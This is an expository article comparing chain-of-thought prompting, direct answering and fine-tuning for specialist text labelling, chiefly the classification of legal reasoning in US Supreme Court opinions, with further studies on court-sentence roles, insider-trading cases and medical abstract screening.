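A model can improve on average and still get worse by this measure, which requires all 25 attempts to be correct. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly will get all 25 attempts right 78% of the time, but at 96% it will do so only 36% of the time. Each chain of thought differs slightly, and occasionally one goes wrong on a question the model would have got right by answering directly. Meincke and colleagues conclude that writing out steps helped with hard questions but introduced occasional errors on easy ones.

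This matters for labelling thousands of documents, because researchers usually label each document once. If step-by-step prompting makes the labels less stable, two runs over the same court opinions will disagree more often, and a finding based on the labels may change between runs. Running the prompt several times on a sample of passages would show how large the problem is.

Asking for written steps helped models with built-in reasoning much less. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Gemini's score for questions answered correctly every time also fell by 13.1 points. The instruction made these models take 20–80% longer, typically 10 to 20 seconds more per question. At 10 extra seconds each, 10,000 documents processed one at a time would take about 28 hours longer.

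### Models that already write steps

An instruction to think step by step can raise accuracy only by changing what the model writes before its answer. If the model would have written good steps anyway, asking for them barely changes the label. Reasoning models already write such steps, and ordinary models increasingly do too. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* notes that developers now train ordinary models on so many step-by-step solutions that the models write them unprompted. In the Wharton study, most replies in the default condition contained a short chain of thought.

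Measurements from 2026 support this. Preet and colleagues tested eight models without built-in reasoning and found a gain of 4.4 points from the step-by-step sentence and 4.6 from plan-and-solve. The four open models that reason by default scored half a point lower with plan-and-solve than without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Switching on built-in reasoning can improve accuracy much more than a prompt can. In the same study, it raised GPT-5.4 from 61.2% to 73.9% on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, but raised Claude Sonnet 4 by only 2.1 points on the sets used to test it. Once reasoning was on, raising its token limit eightfold added between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The models used at most a fifth of the larger allowance, so the limit did not constrain them.

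Asking for step-by-step reasoning may still help a little on tasks where training has not taught models to reason well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" raised the scores of the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions, but brought no gain on competition mathematics. The suggested explanation is that these models were rewarded for correct answers in mathematics during training, so they already reason as well as they can on it. Assigning specialist labels is also unlike competition mathematics, so the instruction might help there too, but a gain of about 1 point would rarely matter in practice.

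All these studies need a baseline without written steps, but many models reason even when told not to. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how this varies with the kind of answer. They switched off the thinking mode of six models, or set it to the minimum if it could not be switched off, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text before each answer contained an actual inference. Five people who labelled a sample of the same texts agreed with its judgements 98.8% of the time on average.

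The table compares this setting with a stricter one that also told the models to answer without reasoning. The shares of replies with reasoning cover all six models, and the accuracies are averages for three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All figures are in per cent.

| Question type | Replies with reasoning, mode off | Replies with reasoning, strict instruction | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, strict instruction |
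|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2 | 0.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 | 77.7 | 72.7 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 | 83.8 | 71.6 |

The models almost always reasoned before answering an open-ended maths problem. Suppressing the reasoning lowered scores by 12 points in mathematics and 5 on multiple-choice questions, but had no effect on yes/no questions, where the models almost never reasoned anyway.

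Whether a model writes out its reasoning depends on the format of the question as well as its subject. Lei and colleagues rewrote one set of numerical exam questions so that the model only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct. The share of replies with reasoning fell from 87% to 37%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Labelling a document with one of three categories looks more like a yes/no question than an open-ended one, so a model with its thinking mode off will probably often give the label at once. In those cases a step-by-step prompt changes what the model writes, but whether it improves the label depends on the task.

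Lei and colleagues also tried forcing a direct answer by writing the start of the reply for the model, as Ariel's team had done. Yes/no accuracy fell by 9 points, even though the replies had contained almost no reasoning before. Starting the reply therefore seems to lower accuracy by itself, at least for these models, so using forced answers as the baseline would exaggerate the benefit of writing out steps. Ariel and colleagues saw little sign of this effect in mathematics. On the competition problems that their models answered briefly when asked to, accuracy was 24.3% for the brief answers and 27.9% for the forced ones.

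The baseline matters less on tasks where writing out steps adds little. On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the models that Ariel and colleagues tested gained a median of 0.7 points. Sprague and colleagues found an average gain of the same size in the literature outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks.

Direct answers are also becoming harder to get from the strongest models. Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher can still ask for only a label, but the model may reason at length before giving it. By contrast, some newer systems, called decision models, score a fixed list of options in a single pass and return no text, so they can't write out steps.

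## Classifying legal reasoning in Supreme Court opinions

In 2023, Thalken and colleagues at Cornell University compared prompting with fine-tuning on a classification task that requires specialist training. Law students had labelled the reasoning in paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or none. The team gave GPT-4 and two smaller models the instructions the students had used, and fine-tuned small models on the students' labels. The fine-tuned models did much better, and the team concluded that a task like this still needs a dataset labelled by experts.

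The prompt that the team called chain-of-thought told the model to give its label before writing any steps, so the experiment didn't directly test whether written steps help with expert labels. Some of the printed averages also don't follow from the scores they are supposed to summarise. The scores for each class still show a lot about what a prompt could do in 2023 and what two thousand labelled paragraphs added.

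### How the students labelled the paragraphs

The codebook illustrates both formal and grand reasoning with passages about Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. In the formal example, from *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the Court asks what "discriminate" meant in 1964, takes the answer from a 1954 dictionary, and concludes that an employer who intentionally treats a person worse because of sex breaks the law. In the grand example, from *Steelworkers v. Weber*, someone challenging a voluntary affirmative action plan relied on the literal words of the statute. The Court replies that a literal reading would defeat the law's purpose, and turns to the legislative history.

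The codebook's example of "none" is a passage about how to prove that one person has assigned a security to another. Its reasoning relies on rules and precedents, much like that of a formal passage, but it does not interpret a statute. A paragraph can therefore look formal and still belong to "none", the largest class.

The paragraphs came from 15,860 opinions issued between 1870 and 2014, which a program selected because words such as "statute" appeared close to words such as "interpret". For most of the project, a quarter of the sampled paragraphs contained a term associated with formal reasoning, such as "plain meaning", a quarter contained one associated with grand reasoning, such as "purpose of congress", and half contained neither. In the last two rounds of labelling, the team raised the share for each kind of term to 40%. These terms were a poor guide to the label, since at least a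 quarter of the paragraphs contained a formal term but the students labelled only 12% formal.

The four students labelled paragraphs throughout the spring semester of 2023. Each week they discussed the paragraphs they had disagreed on most. Before the fifth week, the team added a decision chart, which broke the choice of label into a series of questions. Agreement rose after that and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. The final dataset of 2,748 paragraphs excludes those labelled before the students were reasonably consistent.

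Students could also mark a label as low confidence. They did so for 11% of formal paragraphs, 6% of grand ones and under 2% of the rest, so they were least sure about the class with the fewest examples.

### Three prompts from one codebook

Thalken and colleagues took all three prompts from the codebook to learn whether instructions that work for people also work for a model.

- The definitions prompt contains the codebook's descriptions of the classes.
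- The examples prompt contains one passage for each class, followed by its label. It has no definitions and gives no reasons for the labels.
- The decision-chart prompt, which the team calls chain-of-thought, defines grand and formal reasoning and then lists two questions from the students' chart. One is whether the passage interprets a statute, and the other is whether the interpretation is grand or formal.

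The team tested each prompt on GPT-4, on Llama-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters, and on FLAN-T5-large, a Google model trained to follow instructions. Setting GPT-4's temperature (which controls the randomness of its word choice) to zero and adding a system prompt did not substantially improve its results.

The fine-tuned models were three encoders and two sizes of T5, a model that generates text. The encoders were BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and LEGAL-BERT, which was trained from scratch on American and European legal texts that included Supreme Court cases. The team made five random splits of the paragraphs, each with about 2,060 for training and about 690 for testing. They fine-tuned each model on each training set and scored every fine-tuned and prompted model on the same five test sets.

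They also tried splitting the task between two fine-tuned models, one to find the paragraphs that interpret a statute and another to separate grand from formal reasoning. This scored about the same as a single model with three labels; LEGAL-BERT's macro F1 was 0.69 with the split and 0.70 without it.

### Scores that don't match their averages

The table shows the F1 score for each class, averaged over the five tests, for LEGAL-BERT, the larger T5 and the three GPT-4 prompts. It also shows the macro F1 that Thalken and colleagues reported. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the mean of the three class scores in each row.

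| Model | None | Grand | Formal | Printed macro F1 | Average of the three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGAL-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, examples | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, decision chart | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

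Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, so the last two columns should agree apart from rounding. They agree for LEGAL-BERT but not for GPT-4. GPT-4's lowest class score with the definitions prompt is 0.36, so the average cannot be 0.22. The other formula for macro F1, which averages precision and recall before combining them, doesn't explain the gap, because the reported averages of precision and recall are too low by about the same factor as the macro F1 scores.

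The cause may be how the scoring program counted classes, though this is conjecture. Common scoring software counts every label that appears in either the answer key or the model's replies as a class. If GPT-4 answers even one paragraph with something other than the three labels, the software adds a fourth class with a score of 0 and divides by four instead of three. One such reply in one of the five tests would lower the final average by 5%, which is about the gap for the examples prompt. Producing the gap for the definitions prompt would require three or four different stray replies in each test. That is still very few among some 690 replies, which fits the team's remark that GPT-4 rarely returned anything beyond the label.

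The fine-tuned models offer some support for this explanation. The encoders can only choose among the labels they were trained on, and their printed averages all match their class scores. T5-base writes its label as text, so it can write an invalid one, and its printed average is about 5% lower than its class scores imply.

The main result holds with the corrected averages. LEGAL-BERT beat the best GPT-4 prompt by 0.21 and the worst by 0.24, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. However, GPT-4 was not worse than every fine-tuned model, contrary to the team's claim. The smallest, T5-small, had a macro F1 of 0.48 when choosing among all three labels, because it found only 1% of the formal paragraphs.

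The corrections matter more for the comparison between prompts. In the corrected figures, the decision-chart prompt is 0.01 better than the examples prompt, which could easily be noise. In the printed figures it is 0.11 worse, which would suggest that asking for steps does harm.

The corrected averages also don't support Thalken and colleagues' suggestion that prompting falls further behind as the task gets harder. The team first ran a simpler task, in which the models only had to say whether a paragraph interpreted a statute at all. By the printed averages, LEGAL-BERT led GPT-4 by 0.36 on this task and by 0.48 on the harder one with the definitions prompt. But GPT-4's two class scores on the simpler task are 0.58 and 0.57, so their average can't be the printed 0.46. With both averages corrected, LEGAL-BERT's lead is about 0.24 on each task.

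We can learn little about prompts from the two smaller prompted models, because they gave nearly every paragraph the same label. With the decision-chart prompt, FLAN-T5 found all the formal paragraphs, but only 12% of the paragraphs it labelled formal were formal. Formal paragraphs also make up 12% of the data, so it was labelling almost everything formal.

### What the decision chart changed

The three GPT-4 prompts have almost the same average but lead to different mistakes. With the examples prompt, GPT-4 found 48% of the "none" paragraphs (those that do not interpret a statute), 57% of the grand ones and 65% of the formal ones. With the decision-chart prompt, it found 76% of the "none" paragraphs, 17% of the grand ones and 67% of the formal ones.

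Precision and recall also give an estimate of how many paragraphs received each label. An average test set has about 138 grand paragraphs. GPT-4 with the decision-chart prompt found 17% of them, or about 23. Half of its grand labels were right, so it must have labelled about 47 paragraphs grand. The table gives the same estimate for the other labels. The numbers are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

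| Source of the labels | None | Grand | Formal | Formal as a share of grand and formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 467 | 138 | 82 | 37% |
| LEGAL-BERT | 457 | 153 | 82 | 35% |
| GPT-4, definitions | 213 | 185 | 290 | 61% |
| GPT-4, examples | 261 | 207 | 214 | 51% |
| GPT-4, decision chart | 444 | 47 | 172 | 79% |

The last column matters because Thalken and colleagues wanted this kind of number from the labels. They used LEGAL-BERT to label the rest of the opinions and plotted the share of interpretive paragraphs that were formal each year. LEGAL-BERT makes many individual errors, but they roughly cancel out, so its share is close to the students'. GPT-4 with the decision-chart prompt would have put the formal share at four in five, compared with a little over one in three in the students' labels. With the examples prompt, which has nearly the same macro F1, it would have put the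 share at half.

The decision-chart prompt was also the most accurate of the three, labelling about 63% of all paragraphs correctly, compared with 52% for the examples prompt and 48% for the definitions prompt. But always answering "none" would score 68%, more than GPT-4 with any prompt, and LEGAL-BERT scored 80%.

Correcting for chance with Krippendorff's alpha removes most of the difference between the prompts. GPT-4's agreement with the students' labels is roughly 0.25 with the definitions and examples prompts and a little under 0.3 with the decision chart. The fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT's is about 0.6, close to the 0.63 that the trained students reached with one another.

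The chart had a bigger effect on the students than on GPT-4, but that comparison is rough. The students got the chart after four weeks of practice and kept discussing their disagreements, while GPT-4 got a shortened version of it once, with no feedback.

### The label came first

The decision-chart prompt lists its two questions in order but requires the model to give the label as the first word of its reply, so any explanation comes too late to affect the label.

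GPT-4 seems to have left out most of the explanations. Thalken and colleagues report that it rarely returned any text beyond the label, and the sample reply they print for this prompt is the single word "FORMAL". Unlike reasoning models, GPT-4 also had no separate reasoning stage before its reply, so it was answering directly, with a short decision procedure in its prompt.

The other two prompts also asked for direct answers, since even the prompt with examples has no written steps between each passage and its label. The paper describes plan-and-solve prompting in its review of earlier work but does not test it. The experiment tested none of the three step-by-step methods. It therefore provides no evidence for the paper's conclusion that chain-of-thought prompting may not be enough for specialist labels, though that conclusion could still be right.

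The team tested whether adding the chart's questions to a prompt improves direct answers. With the chart, GPT-4 answered "none" much more often, probably because the question about statutes came first. Prompt wording had a large effect. The simpler task's prompt asked only whether a passage interpreted a statute, and GPT-4 recognised 42% of the passages that did not. The decision-chart prompt asked this as the first of two questions, and the figure was 76%.

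This large effect of wording makes it harder to test fairly whether written steps help. Comparing a prompt that asks for written answers to both questions with the plain definitions prompt would mix the benefit of writing with the benefit of the questions. A fair baseline would contain the same two questions and ask for only the label. The other prompt would differ only in asking the model to write its answers first and put the label on the last line.

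Given the passage from *Steelworkers v. Weber*, the model might write that the Court is interpreting two sections of Title VII, rejects their literal meaning, and relies on the legislative history. A reader can check each claim against the text, and together they support the label "grand". For a less clear passage, the model might only list reasons for both labels.

When GPT-4 answered directly with the definitions prompt, about three-quarters of its errors were "none" paragraphs that it labelled grand or formal. Having it first write down whether a paragraph interprets a statute might prevent some of these errors, but the decision chart removed more than half of them without any written steps.

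### Why the fine-tuned models did better

T5 generates text, as GPT-4 does, so it helps separate the effect of the labelled examples from the effect of model type. After fine-tuning on the students' labels, T5-base averaged 0.68, about the same as BERT. FLAN-T5-large, a larger model from the same family trained to follow instructions, scored no higher than 0.19 with any of the prompts. The labelled paragraphs seem to have mattered much more than the type of model, although the two T5 models also differ in other ways.

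Training on legal text helped only slightly overall. LEGAL-BERT scored 0.70 and ordinary BERT 0.68. The gap was larger on formal paragraphs, where both models did worse (0.55 for LEGAL-BERT and 0.50 for BERT).

The fine-tuned models also learned from the training set that about two-thirds of the paragraphs were "none" and that formal ones were rare. No prompt contained this information, and GPT-4 with the definitions prompt labelled 42% of the paragraphs formal when only 12% were. Including the proportions in the prompt might have helped a lot. But estimating them would require some expert labels too, though far fewer than fine-tuning does.

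The definitions don't specify where to draw the line, and most Supreme Court paragraphs give at least some attention to both consequences and the words of the statute. The students settled many borderline cases in their weekly discussions, and the labels reflect those decisions even where the codebook doesn't. A model trained on the labels can learn from these decisions, but a model given only the codebook has no access to the ones it leaves out.

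The fine-tuned models may also have had an unfair advantage. Thalken and colleagues describe their splits only as random, so paragraphs from one opinion could have ended up in both the training and test sets. An encoder might then have recognised the vocabulary of a case it had seen labelled in training. With 2,748 paragraphs drawn from almost 16,000 opinions, this probably happened too rarely to explain a lead of 0.2.

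The paper acknowledges several limits. The students' agreement was only moderate, and some passages are ambiguous without the rest of the case. The team did not try to optimise the prompts, and they say GPT-4 might do better with others. They also chose models partly for being small enough for ordinary researchers to run. They advise researchers to be cautious with models that have not been fine-tuned, to check the labels against human ones, and to weigh the resources a fine-tuned model needs against the improvement it brings. Labelling the data for the fine-tuned models took weeks, while writing the prompts took very little work.

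The researchers also checked their labels by comparing LEGAL-BERT's yearly averages with the usual account among legal historians. In that account, formal reasoning dominated from the Civil War to the First World War, grand reasoning for much of the twentieth century, and formal reasoning again since about the 1980s. LEGAL-BERT's averages follow this pattern. Formal reasoning declines after *Lochner v. New York* in 1905, which some scholars regard as its high point, and grand reasoning rises sharply in 1937, when the Court began to accept government regulation that it had previously struck down. This is good evidence that the labels track real changes in the Court's reasoning on average, but it doesn't show that any particular paragraph has the right label.

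### Later studies of how judges reason

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, and the closest studies each leave out one side of the comparison.

Thalken and Stiglitz, two members of the original team, have continued with fine-tuning. They trained a large language model on hand-labelled data and used it to measure formal and grand reasoning in Supreme Court opinions from 1870 to 2024. In a companion study of individual judges, they found that most justices end their careers reasoning much as they began, while roughly 15–20% change. They found little sign that these changes follow shifts in a justice's ideology and some evidence that they follow changes among colleagues.

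Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), working in Germany and Czechia, applied a similar approach to Czech law in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*. Four law students labelled 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts as formalistic or not, using a decision chart modelled on the American one. In the paper's example, an appeal arrives one day after a 15-day deadline because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic judge dismisses it because the statute has no exception, while another judge might accept it because dismissal would be unfair. The students reached an agreement of 0.65 on a scale much like Krippendorff's alpha.

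The students also marked eight kinds of argument in each paragraph. They agreed very well on whether a court was citing earlier cases (0.94 to 0.95) but hardly at all on whether it was arguing from practical consequences (about 0.2). Koref and colleagues rewrote the definitions, added examples and drew flowcharts, but this brought only modest improvements for the weakest categories. They conclude that the problem is the concepts, not the guidelines. If so, a better prompt can't solve it either, because a prompt is a set of guidelines for a model, and the model has no settled answer to reach.

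Their best fine-tuned encoder read a whole decision and labelled it with a macro F1 of 82.2%. They then split the task into three steps. One model picks out the paragraphs that contain arguments, another labels the type of each argument, and a small network chooses the final label mainly from the number of arguments of each type. This system scored 83.8%. The difference is too small to mean much on a test set of 29 decisions, but the steps made it easier to see why a decision got its label.

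When the small network received the students' argument labels instead of the model's, it scored 91.7%. Correct intermediate steps were therefore very useful, but the fine-tuned models were not good enough at producing them. A chain of thought faces the same difficulty on this kind of task, because the model has to find the arguments before it can weigh them. Part of the gain may come from the students having chosen both the argument labels and the final labels.

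Koref and colleagues did not test any model with a prompt alone. They plan to label about 300,000 decisions, so they wanted open models that are cheap to run and that others can use to reproduce the results.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026), a benchmark, has the opposite gap. It tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, on decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. The models had to identify which of four traditional kinds of argument, called canons, a sentence uses to interpret a statute. Grammatical arguments rely on the meaning of words, systematic ones on how a provision fits with others, historical ones on what the legislature intended, and teleological ones on the purpose of the rule.

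A sentence's label can depend on what the sentence supports. In one example, the Court says that under section 46 of the electoral act a member loses their seat after a "redetermination" of the result. Taken alone, with the key word in quotation marks, this looks like a grammatical argument about section 46. But the previous sentence concerns the meaning of section 37, and the Court mentions section 46 only to help interpret section 37, which makes the argument systematic. A model given only one sentence can't distinguish the two kinds of argument, so Ringe also included the surrounding sentences and marked the reading that the argument was supposed to support.

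In this test, the models wrote their reasons before answering yes or no, an order the 2023 prompt did not use. An expert wrote the prompts, which included worked examples. The table shows F1 for recognising each canon, averaged over the four models and two sets of prompts. Always answering yes would score 40, since a quarter of the test items are positive.

| Canon | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | 82.9 |
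| Teleological | 70.9 |
| Historical | 70.2 |
| Systematic | 58.4 |

The models did best on the canon with the clearest textual signs, but Ringe found that they relied too heavily on such signs. They tended to call an argument grammatical when it contained the German word for "wording", and systematic when it cited any second provision. They also missed systematic arguments that named no second provision, and sentences that continued an argument without repeating the terms that marked it. Writing reasons first did not prevent these errors, although it may have reduced them.

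Ringe also used a program called GEPA to search automatically for better prompts by rewriting the expert's prompts for each model. For most subtasks, it used 40 labelled items to suggest changes and another 40 to choose between versions. Across the seven yes/no subtasks, the new prompts raised the average F1 of two models by 2.7 and 4.0 points, lowered a third's by 3.1 and left the fourth's unchanged. Thalken and colleagues had warned that an untried prompt might do much better than theirs. Ringe's short search found no such prompt on a similar task, though a longer one might have.

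The benchmark doesn't measure how much the written reasons contributed, because no model answered without them. It also doesn't compare the models with a fine-tuned one. A single doctoral student in law chose all the labels, so it's unknown how often a second expert would disagree. The test for each canon has only 30 positive items, so one extra miss lowers recall by more than 3 percentage points. Ringe also notes that the most capable commercial models might do better than the four tested.

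The missing experiment would be easy to run on the American data, since Thalken and Stiglitz have released their labelled paragraphs and their fine-tuned model. A researcher could give a current model the two questions from the decision chart, prompt it once for the label alone and once for written answers followed by the label, and compare both results with the fine-tuned model's on the same paragraphs. Newer models may have been trained on some of the released labels. A few hundred newly labelled paragraphs would guard against that, but labelling them would again require law students who had learned to apply the codebook.

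## Other specialist labels: court sentences, legal questions and clinical text

Even with all the relevant facts, a prompted model can get a specialist label wrong because it lacks a procedure for turning them into a label, such as counting a patient's symptoms and checking the total against a threshold. It can also get the label wrong because it lacks knowledge, such as what a technical term means or how the experts labeled doubtful cases. Writing out steps could make up for a missing procedure, but it can't supply knowledge that is in neither the prompt nor the model's weights. Experiments on court sentences, insider-trading cases and medical texts contain examples of both problems.

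### Six roles for sentences in court opinions

*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) compared direct answering, a chain-of-thought prompt and fine-tuning on the same task, labeling each sentence of a court opinion with one of six roles: fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. For example, a sentence that recounts testimony is a fact, and a sentence saying that the appellant's only complaint is that the evidence was weak is an issue.

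The project has two sets of sentences. In the first, nine trained students labelled sentences from Texas criminal appeals, and the team later corrected some of the labels. In the second, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters labelled about 2.9 million sentences from Supreme Court opinions. All the accuracy scores below come from 647 of the Texas sentences. Of these, 401 are facts, so a program that always answered "fact" would score 62.0%.

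| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, with examples | CoT prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 65.4 | 45.8 | 75.9 | 85.3 |
| SaulLM, 54 billion (legal) | 67.4 | 64.8 | 72.8 | – |
| law-LLM, 7 billion (legal) | 60.1 | 31.7 | 28.8 | – |
| Qwen3-Thinking, 7 billion | 56.1 | 49.3 | 54.1 | – |
| SaulLM, 7 billion (legal) | 52.1 | 21.6 | 38.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | – |
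| LEGAL-BERT (encoder) | – | – | – | 81.3 |

The CoT prompt raised Llama 3's accuracy by 10.5 points and that of the larger SaulLM by 5.4, from 67.39% to 72.80%. The paper's text mistakenly calls SaulLM's higher score "slightly below" the lower one. Three other models lost between 2 and 31 points. Gemini's score of 5.41% results from a parsing failure. It equals the share of sentences that belong to "other" (35 of 647), so the program probably recorded all of Gemini's replies as "other".

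The team concludes that step-by-step prompting needs a capable model, with at least 8 billion parameters. But the three models that lost accuracy have about 7 billion, and a difference that small can hardly explain the gap between a 10-point gain and a 31-point loss.

### Whether the written steps produced the gain

The CoT prompt tells the model to assign a label, then justify it, then state its confidence. If Llama 3 followed that order, it gave its label before writing any reasoning, as it would under direct prompting. The 2023 experiment on formal and grand reasoning had the same flaw.

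The direct prompt also defines the six roles, while the CoT prompt only lists them and prescribes a more detailed reply format. Formatting alone can have a large effect on this task. With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3 scored 50.5% using one template and 65.1% using another, a bigger difference than the gain from the CoT prompt.

LAMUS ran the CoT prompt ten times with Llama 3, and the scores ranged from 73.7% to 75.6%, with an average of 74.7%. That average is 7.5 points above the 67.2% scored by a better direct template, so luck does not explain the gain. The CoT prompt is clearly better for this model, but the experiment can't show that the written steps are the reason.

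If the steps did help, it is probably because explicit tests can settle most sentence roles, though nobody has tested this explanation. Under the annotation guidelines, a sentence that refers to a rule, law or holding gets the label "rule", even if it goes on to apply the rule to the case. A fact sentence states events without reasoning about them, and a conclusion settles an issue. Someone could turn these guidelines into a short list of yes/no questions, most of them answerable from the sentence alone. The formal/grand task has only one such question, whether the paragraph interprets a statute, and the rest requires judgement.

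The F1 scores for each role fit this explanation loosely.

| Role | Test sentences | Llama 3, CoT prompt | LEGAL-BERT, fine-tuned | Llama 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 401 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Issue | 27 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Rule | 34 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Analysis | 92 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Conclusion | 58 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Other | 35 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

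"Rule" has the most explicit test and is the only role on which the prompted model beat LEGAL-BERT. But there are only 34 rule sentences, and the CoT prompt doesn't contain the test.

Llama 3's accuracy fell from 67.2% with no labelled examples to 53.9% with 100. The team thinks the examples, which were generic legal excerpts, differed too much from the language of Texas criminal courts. The mix of labels may also have lowered the model's accuracy. Facts made up 62% of the test sentences but only about a fifth of the examples, which came in groups of five with one sentence per category.

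### What the labelled sentences added

Fine-tuning the same Llama 3 model on 2,585 labelled sentences raised its accuracy to 80.4% in one configuration and 85.3% in the best of 36. The team compared the configurations on the test sentences, so the best score is probably a little too high. Fine-tuning was between 4 and 9 points more accurate than the CoT prompt. Because the model is the same, this gain can't come from a difference between encoders and models that write text.

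People labelled the Texas sentences first, so there is little concern that the accuracy scores favour the prompted models because a similar model wrote the answer key. But GPT-4 then chose most of the labels for people to recheck. It flagged 1,058 sentences, and reviewers corrected the labels they found to be wrong. Wrong labels that matched GPT-4's judgements were unlikely to be rechecked, so the corrections moved the key closer to those judgements.

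It is unclear how much the answer key changed. The paper reports that 273 of the 1,058 flagged labels were wrong, but also estimates that 785 labels, or 19.4% of the dataset, were wrong in total. Since 785 is 1,058 minus 273, the paper may have swapped the counts of wrong and correct flagged labels. Either way, the fine-tuned models were also trained on the corrected labels, so any drift towards GPT-4's answers probably helped them as well.

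The Supreme Court labels would be a much less fair test. Two experts labelled a sample of 600 of these sentences, 100 for each role the model had assigned. They agreed with each other on 87.3% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. On average, the experts agreed with the model's labels 89.2% of the time.

Unless the experts could see Llama's labels while they worked, that is good evidence that most of the labels are reasonable. But a benchmark built on them would count Llama's mistakes as correct answers. It would favour prompted models that make the same mistakes, and a model fine-tuned on the labels would learn to repeat them.

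### An expert's procedure for insider-trading cases

A more direct way to test whether a model lacks a procedure is to give it one. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, did this with 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. Legal experts and trained students, helped by a language model, broke each decision into about 43 fields, such as when the inside information arose, when the trader learned of it, which laws applied and how large the fine was.

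The team gave 19 models a description of each case and asked for a legal analysis. The standard prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning and a conclusion. A second version added the steps experts follow: the formation of the inside information, the trader's awareness of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the law and the penalty. The main score is the share of the experts' fields that the model's analysis matched. Dates and amounts had to match exactly, while descriptions only had to be close in meaning.

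| Model | Standard prompt | With the experts' path | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion (Chinese version) | 46.8 | 53.9 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 71.8 | +5.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 63.6 | 67.4 | +3.8 |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 72.5 | 70.1 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7 | 62.3 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 65.8 | 58.6 | −7.2 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 65.7 | 55.5 | −10.2 |

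The experts' path raised the scores of 13 models and lowered those of six, for an average gain of only 0.8 points. All four models trained on legal texts gained 0.2 to 6.7 points, while four of the seven reasoning models scored lower. The path seems to have helped some models that lacked a good procedure of their own and hindered some that already had one.

In one case, an official bought shares in December 2007, a week before the news became public. DeepSeek-R1 cited the securities law in force at the time when given the standard prompt, but the 2019 version when given the experts' path. The path evidently disrupted its use of information about the older law that it already had. Yu and colleagues report better results when the models devised their own path and then followed it than when they followed the experts' path.

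The score is an imperfect measure of legal reasoning because the fields include the trader's gender and year of birth, which a sound analysis might well leave out. The team also had a DeepSeek model grade the reasoning, but each analysis came with the name of the prompt that produced it, which may have affected the grades.

In this benchmark, adding a correct expert procedure to the prompt did not reliably improve performance. The benchmark can't show whether written steps improve on direct answering, because even the standard prompt included an instruction to write them. It also has no model fine-tuned on these cases.

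### Screening medical abstracts

Before reviewing the research on a drug, medical researchers read hundreds or thousands of abstracts to decide which studies might belong in the review. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tested models on these decisions for 15 groups of drugs. On average, experts had accepted 19% of the abstracts.

The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient averaged over the 15 topics. A coefficient of 1 means perfect labels, and 0 means labels no better than chance. The prompted scores are also averaged over four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

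| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.199 |
| Zero-shot CoT, one call | 0.188 |
| Relevant phrases first, then the label (two calls) | 0.181 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned encoder | 0.32 |
| SciDeBERTa, encoder for scientific text, fine-tuned | 0.40 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts | 0.41 |

Proboszcz and Cichosz compared CoT with a direct prompt that scored 0.171, which made CoT look slightly better, but that prompt also differed in wording and answer format. The table instead uses a direct prompt from an earlier experiment in the same paper, which matches the CoT prompt except for "Let's think step by step". CoT brought no gain over this fairer baseline. It might have done a little better with a higher token limit, since the team cut replies off after 256 tokens and a long chain could have ended before the label.

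All the trained classifiers did far better than the prompts. Even naive Bayes did, though it is decades older than language models. The prompted models accepted too many abstracts. With the direct prompt in the table, they found 85% of the abstracts that belonged in a review, but only about a quarter of the ones they accepted belonged there.

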